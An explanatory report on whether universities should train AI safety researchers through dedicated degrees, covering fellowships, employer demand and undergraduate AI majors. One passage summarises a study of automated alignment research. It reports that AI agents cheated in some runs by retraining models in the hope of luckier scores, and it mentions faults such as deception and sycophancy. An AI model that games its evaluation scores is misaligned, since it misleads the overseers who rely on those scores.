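# Whether universities should train AI safety researchers through dedicated degrees and programmes

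## The question and the routes into AI safety research

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend), interpretability (studying how a model computes its outputs), evaluation, assurance and governance. People have entered the field through ordinary PhDs, short fellowships outside universities, and their own reading. A few universities now offer dedicated programmes, which are degrees, doctoral centres or credit-bearing diplomas whose stated subject is AI safety or a named part of it. People disagree about whether more universities should do the same, and the evidence is thin. Most figures on graduates' later work come from the programmes themselves.

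Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. That definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They find that many people in the field speak and act as though AI safety covered only catastrophic risks from future systems. Anyone who writes a syllabus has to choose between these definitions, because only the broad one overlaps heavily with existing courses in technology ethics.

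### What AI safety researchers do

One problem in alignment is how a person can check a model's answers to questions that the person could not answer. One proposal, debate, sets the model against a second system, often a copy of itself. The model defends its answer, the second system attacks it, and the person judges which won. To test whether this helps, a researcher picks a subject in which the model knows more than the judge but less than an expert. The judge supervises the model through debates, and the expert then marks the results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this test, which researchers call sandwiching. The test is limited because it needs an expert, but researchers hope that a method which passes will also work where no expert exists.

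An evaluation researcher might test whether a language model will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical. She first writes a threat model, which describes what an imagined attacker wants, knows and can do. Then she plays the attacker and tries to get the model to give her the instructions.

Assurance researchers assemble the tests and proofs that would justify trusting a system in a particular use. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* compared the work to the hazard analysis done before the American regulator lets an aircraft fly, but for an aircraft with AI components. The researcher lists the ways such a component could fail, traces the consequences of each failure, and looks for a design that contains the failure.

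Governance work is further from engineering. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, gives the example of drafting norms for when a developer should withhold a model from publication.

These four jobs draw on machine learning, computer security, safety engineering and public policy. No existing department teaches all of these subjects to one student, which supports the case for a new degree but also makes it doubtful that one degree could cover them all.

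### How the field grew up outside universities

Organised work on alignment began at a small non-profit. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers of such systems and in 2012 took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Oxford was an early exception to the pattern of work outside universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, as Burden et al. recount.

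The field stayed tiny for a long time. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that MIRI and the Oxford institute together spent $1.75 million in 2014 and did almost all of the field's work that year. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had safety programmes, and total spending had reached perhaps $6.6 million. AI Impacts attaches caveats to all of these numbers.

Newcomers found AI safety outside their university courses. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological paper, traces the community's growth to web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It opens with an imagined computer science student whose degree contributes nothing to her interest in safety. She joins a student society, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a technology company.

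In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. The funder understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new money. It hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and would establish the subject within machine learning. It also had the impression, from an unfinished investigation, that new academic centres were a very common part of successful attempts to build a field, which is an argument for involving universities. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a renewal of $11,955,246 over a further five years, with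 student training now among the stated purposes.

Many academics kept their distance. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most of them wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the feeling to being suspicious of someone who wants to "recruit you to their religion". Both spoke to the news site Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Doctoral students also have trouble building a dissertation if they cannot publish, and the commenter who drew the aircraft comparison thought purely theoretical work on extinction risk was hard to publish in the usual computer science venues, though they admitted to having little data.

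Meanwhile the research moved to companies and non-profits. DeepMind and later OpenAI could offer computing power, time and salaries that universities could not. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Slow academic publishing also contributed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. As the companies began to sell products, from about 2022, they tightened control over what their staff could publish, which led some researchers to prefer non-profits. Those non-profits depend heavily on a few donors. The largest named in the article is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder.

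This history is accurate for research on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, but much less accurate for safety research as a whole. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of academic literature, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and screened the results down to 383 papers. The largest group studied how models fail when their data contains noise or outliers. Others dealt with adversarial attacks, learning agents that must explore without breaking things, and mathematical proofs that a system stays within set limits. Much of this work continues older engineering research. The review leans towards academia by design, since it took mainly peer-reviewed papers and left out the forums where much alignment research first appears. Its search also ended in November 2023.

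A later count supports this. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits academic institutions with 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, and companies with 255, after dividing each paper among its authors' institutions. Safety made up about 14% of the academic papers on generative AI and 20% of the corporate ones. The totals depend on which institutions one counts, and they leave out research that companies don't publish. Still, universities were always part of this research, though they mostly lacked work on alignment and teaching under the name of AI safety.

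That has begun to change. In the 2023 forum post, a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam reported that one faculty member there wanted to design a course on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, and that four others were reading about the risks with an open mind. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says that academia has no shortage of students. Advertisements for doctoral places have started to mention safety. jobRxiv's *Funded PhDs in multi-agent AI safety, security, and privacy* (2026) offers places under one supervisor at the University of Miami for 2027. These examples are anecdotal, but they would have been surprising ten years ago.

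### The routes

A newcomer can now choose among seven routes. The degree rows below follow common British and American practice, from which individual programmes depart.

| Route | Typical length | Who pays | Who supervises | What the person leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate major | Three or four years | The student and family, with loans or public subsidy | Lecturers, and often a project supervisor in the final year | A bachelor's degree |
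| Single course | One term | Nobody separately: the fees for the wider degree cover it | The lecturer | Credit towards another degree, sometimes a small project |
| Taught master's | One or two years | Usually the student, sometimes a scholarship | Lecturers, then a dissertation supervisor | A master's degree and a dissertation |
| Doctoral centre | About four years | Public research funds, with universities and partner organisations | Academic supervisors, alongside shared training for the cohort | A PhD and a cohort of colleagues |
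| Ordinary PhD | Three or four years in Britain, five or six in the United States | The university, the supervisor's grants, a foundation or a company | One main academic supervisor | A PhD and published papers |
| Independent fellowship | Some months | Donors or an AI company, which usually pay the fellow a stipend | A mentor from a company, non-profit or university | A paper or other research output and a referee, but no degree |
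| Self-directed route | No fixed length | Savings, another job or a small grant | Nobody, or whoever offers advice | Public work, but no credential |

A doctoral centre here means a British Centre for Doctoral Training, which admits funded PhD students in yearly cohorts and trains them together on one theme. The best-known independent fellowship is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. AI companies now run fellowships too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a placement from September 2026 to February 2027 that provides a stipend and mentoring by OpenAI staff. Applicants need letters of reference but no particular academic credentials. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), one person's catalogue of funded routes for outsiders, reports that most of the programmes it lists require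 neither a PhD nor previous machine learning publications.

Funding differs greatly between routes. According to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, fellows at Anthropic in the United States receive $3,850 a week for four months, and each has about $15,000 a month for computing. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives a doctoral student $7,000 a year for computing and conferences combined, and nothing for tuition or living costs. The difference in total support is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because a PhD student normally has other funding. Companies sometimes provide that funding too. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) announces that Mace AI will fund one doctoral student in a safety laboratory at the University of Virginia.

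### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about dedicated programmes often slide between three questions.

*Should universities teach AI safety at all?* A university could do this by offering one elective course. Open Philanthropy's case for the Berkeley centre supports doing that much, since people are unlikely to choose a subject they have never encountered, but it does not require a degree in AI safety. An opponent would have to show that the material is too weak to teach, or that the staff who could teach it would do more good elsewhere.

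*Does AI safety need its own degree?* Someone can favour an elective in AI safety but oppose a degree. The field is arguably pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its central problems, methods and standards of success. A department can rewrite a single course the next year, but opening a three-year degree commits it to some view of what the subject is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that a discipline's boundaries affect what its researchers read, who they collaborate with and who the public treats as an expert. A degree could therefore give the field a common base, but it could also entrench a boundary drawn in the wrong place.

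*Is such a degree the best route for a given student?* This depends on the student's background. An experienced software engineer may need a mentor and a research project far more than two years of lectures, while an eighteen-year-old will probably take some degree anyway. It also depends on the student's timelines, meaning their forecasts of when AI systwill reach a given level of capability. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that a person who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel unable to stand around writing papers. A four-year doctorate would presumably seem even worse to that person, but quite reasonable to someone who expects the same thing in 2050.

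The answers can come apart. A university may be right to open a master's degree that a particular applicant would be wrong to take.

### What an outcome figure can show

Programmes usually defend themselves by citing outcomes, such as the share of graduates who now work in the field or have published. Interpreting these figures requires two concepts. A selection effect is a difference in graduates' results that comes from whom a programme admitted rather than what it taught them. A counterfactual effect is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the programme.

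Suppose a fellowship takes 50 people, and 40 of them hold safety jobs a year later. If 30 of the 50 would have found such jobs anyway, because the fellowship picked people employers already wanted, then its counterfactual effect is 10 jobs.

Real figures seldom include how many participants would have done as well without the programme. According to Business Today, Anthropic told applicants that more than 80% of its earlier fellows had produced papers or other public technical work. The company selected those fellows from among its applicants, paid them to work full time and asked them for this kind of output. The figure shows that the fellowship delivers what it promises, but not how many of the same people would have published from a PhD or a job.

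Selection can mislead comparisons of people's beliefs as well as their careers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that researchers at the leading companies regularly discussed AI systems that improve AI, while academics described their surroundings as sceptical. The company researchers remarked that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. If they are right, some of the difference existed before anyone changed jobs and was not caused by working at a company.

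A programme could estimate its counterfactual effect by following the applicants it narrowly rejected and comparing them with those it narrowly accepted. It would get a better estimate by drawing lots among borderline applicants. The effect might be negative if the programme drew people away from something that would have served them better.

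## What employers ask for and how many people are being trained

A new degree helps its graduates only if employers want to hire them. The most detailed public accounts of what safety employers want come from the MATS fellowship, whose staff interviewed people across the field in 2024 and again in late 2025. MATS trains researchers for many of these employers, so it knows them well, but it also benefits if they turn out to want people trained through fellowships.

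### What employers wanted in 2024

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The interviews only partly supported the common claim that the field's main shortage was of research leads, meaning people who generate and select research ideas and direct others' work on them. The claim fitted mid-sized organisations best, but even those often cared more about soft skills than about new ideas.

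The paper sorts researchers into three types. A connector thinks up new research agendas and links theory to experiment. An iterator runs experiments quickly and uses the result of each to choose the next one to run. An amplifier understands the research but contributes most by managing people and projects, or by explaining the work to others.

Most employers wanted iterators. The safety teams at large AI companies wanted experienced iterators to work through their long backlogs of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put iterators first, because most had formed around one founder's vision and had little need for a second visionary. Organisations of 10 to 30 people put amplifiers first, because they had begun to need managers. Academics wanted iterators too, but valued connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

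Readers of the report raised some good objections. One pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, because new agendas often need new organisations, which have no vacancies until somebody founds them. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the team's most important vacancy was for managers. A co-author replied that each manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a team can urgently need one manager while the field needs far more iterators than managers.

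The types also differ in how people learn the work. According to yams and colleagues, a technically able person can become a useful iterator fairly quickly, given a problem and some support, although someone hired from outside the field may need six months or more of extra study. That favours a short conversion course over a three-year degree. Connectors need much longer, and they improve mainly by arguing with experienced researchers. This is closer to a doctorate, and it fits the usual argument that a PhD trains research leads. But yams and colleagues thought that amplifiers learned most of what they needed from ordinary work experience.

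### What had changed by the end of 2025

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and the governance findings are based on fewer interviews than the technical ones.

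Teichman found that organisations had plenty of promising junior candidates but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse, so even employers with money to hire waited for people who needed almost no supervision. Some larger organisations had senior staff with time to supervise, but internal limits on headcount prevented them from hiring.

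His findings on credentials should worry anyone planning a degree. Employers relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trusted, and learned more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references carried little weight because, in a remark Teichman quotes, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

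But the same interviews also support university training. Employers complained that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A doctoral supervisor watches a student for years, and can tell safety employers how independently the student works if they already trust the supervisor's judgment. A degree taught by people these employers do not know would lack this advantage. However, some employers wanted shorter trials of about four weeks, so that they could screen four or five times as many candidates.

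The interviews also identify skills that a university would struggle to teach. At the leading AI companies, one group of engineers turns safety research into product changes. They have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Teichman reports that nobody can study this work outside those companies, which mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. In governance, employers wanted people who understood how legislatures and agencies work in practice, which candidates learn mainly through placements in government. A master's degree could include such a placement, but lectures on policy would not replace it.

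Demand had also begun to shift. Employers still mainly wanted iterators, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, according to a reply to a reader's question. This is a serious gap for universities, because a department that opens a three-year degree in 2027 has to guess what employers will want in 2030, and nobody has yet shown that these interviews can predict that.

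BlueDot, which runs free courses on AI safety, reached similar conclusions from a smaller exercise. Its staff spoke to hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. These managers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks. They would accept an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere in place of years in AI safety. BlueDot does not break down the answers, and the article ends by recommending BlueDot's own 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation.

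BlueDot's findings support MATS's less than independent findings would, because the field is small and the two may well have interviewed some of the same people. Both also asked only employers, who naturally prefer candidates that somebody else has already trained.

### What job advertisements ask for

Job advertisements provide a partial check on the interviews. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Weronika Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of AI safety and security vacancies, up to March 2026, from the job board of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The board's staff had tagged each vacancy with the main skills it needed. Research was the most common, at 43% of postings, followed by policy at 24% and software engineering at 21%. The mix varied widely between employers.

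| Employer | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | Research 54%, policy 39%, software engineering 33% |

Most surprisingly, nearly half of AI companies' postings required information security skills, more than required research skills. A degree that taught only alignment would prepare students poorly for those jobs. Employers also wanted combinations of skills, and nearly half of the policy postings and nearly half of the software engineering postings required research skills as well. This gives some support for a degree that crosses departments, although a computer scientist who takes a few policy courses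 might do equally well.

Zurek's count misses the many posts, particularly senior ones, that employers fill without advertising, and a single posting may cover several hires. The tags record skills rather than qualifications, so they do not show how many employers wanted a PhD.

Individual job advertisements give only limited evidence of what employers ask for. The non-profit FAR.AI, in an advertisement for a research scientist, lists a PhD or several years of research experience among the things applicants "may have", and it welcomes unconventional backgrounds. For a 2026 post on its model transparency team, the British government's AI Security Institute asked for a record of relevant, high-quality work and counted blog posts as well as technical publications. In another advertisement, the institute sought people with a research record and experience of writing threat models or safety cases,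 in AI or another field such as cybersecurity.

Three advertisements from two employers are too few to show how often a PhD is necessary, but they fit the interviews, since both employers accept evidence of good work done outside a doctorate. A PhD may still help considerably, because many people build a research record while doing one. A dedicated master's degree could also help if its students finished with public research, but the certificate alone would do little for them.

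### Fellows and vacancies

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Zurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026. She reports that many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She had not yet published the research behind these figures, and she had worked in the field for only four months. Governance fellowships are harder to count, but her best guess is that several hundred people complete one each year.

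Because people apply to several programmes, a 3% acceptance rate does not mean that 3% of aspiring researchers find a place. Someone who applied to ten programmes that each picked 3% of applicants by an independent lottery would have about a 26% chance of at least one offer. Real programmes don't pick at random, so strong candidates have a much better chance and weak ones a much worse one. The acceptance rate at MATS itself is somewhat higher than Zurek's figure. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers, a little over 5%.

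The job postings that Zurek counted average about 1,200 a year over three years. Only about 520 of those needed research skills, and some were for senior staff. The current rate may be higher because the field has been growing. *Field Building Analysis*, a secondary online compilation, puts the whole field at roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. If that is roughly right, the fellows finishing in 2026 outnumber everyone who worked in the field in 2025.

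This comparison probably exaggerates the surplus, because some fellows return to a PhD or an existing job and others are counted more than once. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found that 13 people had moved directly between MATS and another programme, SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. Even with generous allowances for both, supply would match demand only if a great many junior research posts were missing from the job board.

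The number of people being trained in AI safety research is still growing. MATS has moved from two cohorts a year to three, and OpenAI's fellowship took its first participants in September 2026. If a university opened a degree now, its graduates would compete with people from these programmes for jobs.

Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite thousands of applicants. A shortage of mentors cannot explain places that stay empty when mentors are available. Perhaps too few applicants are good enough, in which case better university preparation would help, or perhaps the programmes cannot tell which applicants are good.

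Some evidence suggests that fellowships select applicants poorly. The analysis of MATS admissions found that scores on a programming test helped to predict who got in, but across three cohorts had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. In 2024, MATS staff had treated faster completion of the same test as a sign of a better iterator. All the application data together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, which makes these relations look weaker than they would be among all applicants. Still, fellowships are probably rejecting a fair number of people who would have done well. A master's degree could give those people a second way into the field, though improving the application process would cost much less.

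### Entrants, experienced people or mentors

The interviews suggest that existing organisations cannot employ many more people, so a general shortage of entrants, which almost any new degree would help to ease, is the least convincing diagnosis. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* defends something close to that diagnosis, arguing that the safety field will need more people across the board because the AI industry is growing faster than it is. That may be right about how many people ought to work on safety, but it does not show that existing organisations can employ them. Particular specialities may still be short of entrants. Zurek, for example, found very few programmes that train people in AI security, despite the demand at AI companies.

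The evidence for a shortage of experienced people is much better, since MATS and BlueDot both heard about it from employers. A bachelor's degree would do nothing about this shortage for many years. A one-year or part-time master's for engineers, security specialists and civil servants might help sooner, because its students would already have the experience employers want. But they may not need a year of study. BlueDot says capable outsiders mainly lack context, which it offers to supply in a 30-hour course. BlueDot has an interest in promoting its own course, but a university would still have to explain what the rest of its master's added.

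Management posts call for experience of running teams, which people usually acquire at work and an AI safety degree is unlikely to provide. About 18 months after the 2024 report, Ryan Kidd of MATS called amplifiers the field's "low hanging fruit" on the podcast Into AI Safety. Zurek also found research managers particularly hard to recruit, and she notes that a good one need not be a great researcher.

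A degree could ease or worsen a shortage of mentors, because it uses mentors as well as producing them. If a university hires a senior researcher from a non-profit to run a master's course, the non-profit loses a supervisor and the students compete for that person's time, so the field might end up worse off. If the university instead persuades three of its existing professors of machine learning or computer security to supervise safety projects, the field gains three mentors. A doctoral programme could also produce mentors, though only after four years or more.

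The case for a new degree depends heavily on who would teach it. Employers complain that they lack senior staff, which is a reason to favour programmes that bring new supervisors into the field over those that compete for existing ones.

### Will AI take over junior research work?

A student choosing a degree also has to consider whether there will be a job at the end of it. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. AI agents already write much of the code in some teams, and experienced engineers get more out of them because they notice bad designs that junior engineers tend to accept and others then have to rewrite. The interviewees thought that judgement about which research to pursue would become more valuable as a result.

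Anthropic produced more direct evidence in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested whether AI agents could do a common kind of empirical alignment research. The study covered ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence). For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once a monitoring system had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

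The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model answered honestly 40% of the time and training raised this to 70%, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. A geometric mean combined the benchmarks for each fault, so a method scored zero overall if any one of them did not improve.

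The agents found improvements for all ten faults. The improvements also held on a benchmark the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, against $150 an hour for a human researcher.

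The contest favoured the agents, which made about 150 attempts per fault, while the humans submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed. The best of 150 noisy results will look better than it is. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and that the human proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison.

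The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of around ten percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered scores on a test of following instructions. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, usually by training the same model again in the hope of a luckier score.

Most importantly, the task suited automation. Humans had already chosen the faults, built the benchmarks and defined success, and each experiment took half an hour. Much alignment research has no agreed measure of success, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to it. The study is good evidence that AI can do some of a junior iterator's work on problems that somebody else has carefully specified, but poor evidence about whether it can find and specify those problems itself.

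One result nevertheless gives reason to doubt that human judgement about research will remain scarce. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no difference to performance. At least on these tasks, choosing a promising method was no harder to automate than testing it.

A degree that mainly taught students to run standard experiments would therefore be a risky investment, particularly for someone who would not graduate until 2030. Students would do better to learn how to design a benchmark or recognise when a high score is misleading. Yet automation could strengthen the case for universities. People have usually developed research judgement by doing a lot of junior work. If employers stop paying juniors to do it, somebody else will have to pay for their training, and universities are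 among the few institutions that already fund people for years while they learn to do research.

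## Undergraduate study: AI majors and single courses in AI safety

No university seems to offer a bachelor's degree in AI safety. Eight web searches in 2026, four of them in Chinese and one about Singapore, didn't find any. None of them specifically covered India or continental Europe, so they could easily have missed a new or little-known degree there.

The evidence is best for China, where the government publishes a national catalogue of undergraduate majors. The 2025 edition, *普通高等学校本科专业目录* (China's Ministry of Education, 2025), includes artificial intelligence, information security, cyberspace security and AI education, but not AI safety. The ministry added 38 majors in 2026. *38 new majors added in cutting-edge fields* (Zou, 2026) names 11 of them, including commercial AI and embodied intelligence (roughly, AI that acts through robots and other machines), and none of the 11 concerns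 safety. A Chinese university could still teach AI safety inside one of its AI or security majors.

Elsewhere, the nearest degrees combine computing with ethics or policy. The closest in title is a bachelor of science at San Diego State University in California. According to the university's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Responsibility Major*, it will prepare students to "understand, oversee, and evaluate" AI and to think about whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. In Canada, the University of Guelph's *U of G’s New Bachelor of AI Puts Humans at Centre* (2026) announces a four-year degree with a heavy emphasis on ethics, governance and communication. Singapore's Nanyang Technological University planned to admit the first 60 students to a degree in AI and society in August 2024. According to EDB Singapore's *NTU offers new degree and scholar programmes in AI*, students study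 how AI can perpetuate inequality, bias and misinformation.

Whether these degrees count as AI safety degrees depends on the definition. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, San Diego State arguably teaches part of AI safety under another name. Students who want to do alignment or interpretability research would probably find little about either in these degrees.

### The general AI major

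The general AI major is the nearest precedent with any track record for an undergraduate degree in AI safety, and it has spread quickly in the United States. Carnegie Mellon University opened the first in 2018. Five American schools offered one in 2021, according to *Can a major in AI help students in a shaky job market?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Researchers at Northeastern University have since counted at least 74 majors and 89 minors, and at least a dozen more schools planned to open majors in 2026.

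In The College Fix's *Universities report boom in AI courses, degrees amid surging employer demand*, Stephen Rowe of the Cato Institute, a think tank, gives a much higher figure of nearly 200 AI majors. The two counts may use different rules. For example, the State University of New York at Buffalo advertises seven "AI-focused" bachelor's degrees, which a researcher could count as seven majors, as one, or as none if they mainly apply AI to other subjects.

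At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the number of students majoring in AI and decision-making rose from 37 in 2022–23 to 328 in 2025–26. The major is clearly popular, but these figures do not show how many of the students would otherwise have studied computer science at MIT and taken many of the same courses.

When Carnegie Mellon's AI degree was new, many British universities already offered computer science degrees with an emphasis on AI, according to ITPro's *First AI undergraduate degree launches in the US*. British universities now offer degrees titled AI too, and City St George's, part of the University of London, scheduled two to start in September 2026. The Swiss technical university EPFL has also announced a bachelor's degree in AI. Students will learn the mathematics and computing behind AI and assess its ethical and social implications, according to Petersen (2026)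 in *EPFL introduces a new Bachelor in Artificial Intelligence*.

Carnegie Mellon's AI major is close to a computer science degree. Its students take computer science, mathematics, statistics, computational modelling, machine learning and symbolic computation, along with a compulsory course in ethics and social responsibility, according to BestColleges' *Top Colleges for Earning a Bachelor’s Degree in AI*. The university has approved 33 courses for the major. It also offers AI as a minor and as a second major.

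Some of the strongest departments have not created an AI major. The *Los Angeles Times* article *USC and UCLA bet big on AI* reports that Stanford offers AI as one of ten tracks in its computer science major. Berkeley has no undergraduate AI degree, though it recently announced a professional master's. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) has no AI major or minor, and says it teaches students the fundamentals so that they can apply them in many fields.

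These decisions are weaker evidence against specialist degrees than they might seem. A Stanford student on the AI track probably learns much of what an AI major elsewhere learns. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, which are also strong in the subject, chose to open majors. The Los Angeles Times does not report why Stanford and Berkeley did not, and the reasons may have been administrative. But Stanford, Berkeley and Caltech show that a university can train excellent AI researchers without a separate degree, and the same could be true of safety researchers.

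### What AI majors require on safety

Nearly all the new AI programmes require an ethics course, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the semester-long course at the University of Southern California (USC), students discuss who is responsible when a self-driving car injures someone, how bias gets into algorithms that the police use, and how much hidden human labour goes into systems that companies advertise as automated.

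UC Santa Barbara's *Bachelor of Science in Artificial Intelligence* similarly has a "Responsible AI" component, made up of a seminar and a new course on ethics, privacy, fairness and bias. Other universities cover the subject more briefly. One learning outcome of Case Western Reserve University's *Artificial Intelligence, BA* includes the ability to judge the social benefits and risks of the applications that students build.

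All of this belongs to AI safety in the broad sense, but a student could probably meet these requirements without testing a model for a dangerous capability or studying how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisor. Peyton Hornberger, a spokesperson for the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told The College Fix that AI programmes should add reading on superintelligence, existential risk and current harms. She described alignment and interpretability as the most important and least explored areas of AI development. Her group exists to promote this view, but the published requirements support her complaint that undergraduates can easily miss these subjects.

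The rest of the AI major may matter more to a future safety researcher than the ethics course. Santa Barbara's students take machine learning, deep learning, natural language processing and a new course on the mathematics of AI. Someone who wants to study how a language model deceives its users needs most of these first. A general AI major provides much of the technical preparation for safety research, and one or two more courses might cover what it lacks.

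### Should students specialise at eighteen?

The best argument for an undergraduate degree in AI safety is that people would notice it. An eighteen-year-old reading a university prospectus has probably never heard of MATS. They would learn from a named degree that the field exists and that people make careers in it. The growth at MIT suggests that a new title can attract many students.

However, popularity with students is a poor guide to how many graduates the field could employ. USC expects its AI major to take about 50 new students a year. If ten universities opened AI safety majors of that size, they would eventually produce about 500 graduates a year. That is nearly one for every research vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board, and many of those vacancies would not suit somebody with only a bachelor's degree. Most of the graduates would have to continue studying or work in something else.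 That need not be a bad outcome, since most physics graduates don't become physicists, but the degree would have to prepare students for other careers too.

It is also unclear whether employers would give the title much weight. Reid Simmons, who directs Carnegie Mellon's AI major, expects technology companies to favour elite universities with a track record, much as elite law firms do. He has an obvious interest in that being true, but Charles Isbell, chancellor of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which has no stand-alone AI degree, holds a similar view. He told the New York Times that he was not worried about universities adding a few courses to an already good computer science degree, but was worried about those "just trying to shift into this space". On both accounts, employers would judge an AI safety degree mainly by the department behind it. Safety employers similarly told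 MATS that they trusted people they knew far more than credentials.

The main argument against early specialisation is that students would lose breadth in mathematics and computer science. Brent Harrison, the University of Kentucky's director of undergraduate AI studies, denies that its AI major has this drawback. He says in LEX 18's *University of Kentucky launches state's first artificial intelligence bachelor's degree* that students still get everything they would get from a computer science degree and can apply for nearly all the same jobs.

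He may be right, but then the two degrees cannot differ much. Kentucky's AI major has 120 credits, and each new AI course has to replace something, presumably an elective. The New York Times found that many AI curricula overlap substantially with computer science, and that sometimes only a handful of new courses distinguish them. If an AI safety major likewise kept almost all of computer science, students would lose little, but the department could have offered the few new courses as electives. If it replaced a large part of computer science, students who changed their minds at twenty, or who later found no safety job, would have a real problem.

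A university can reduce this problem by delaying the choice. The National University of Singapore's *Bachelor of Computing in Artificial Intelligence* explains that the university admits AI and computer science students together and asks them to declare a degree at the end of their fourth semester. Anyone who does not choose AI stays in computer science. Students entering a safety degree on this model would already have studied some machine learning and would have a much better idea of what they were choosing.

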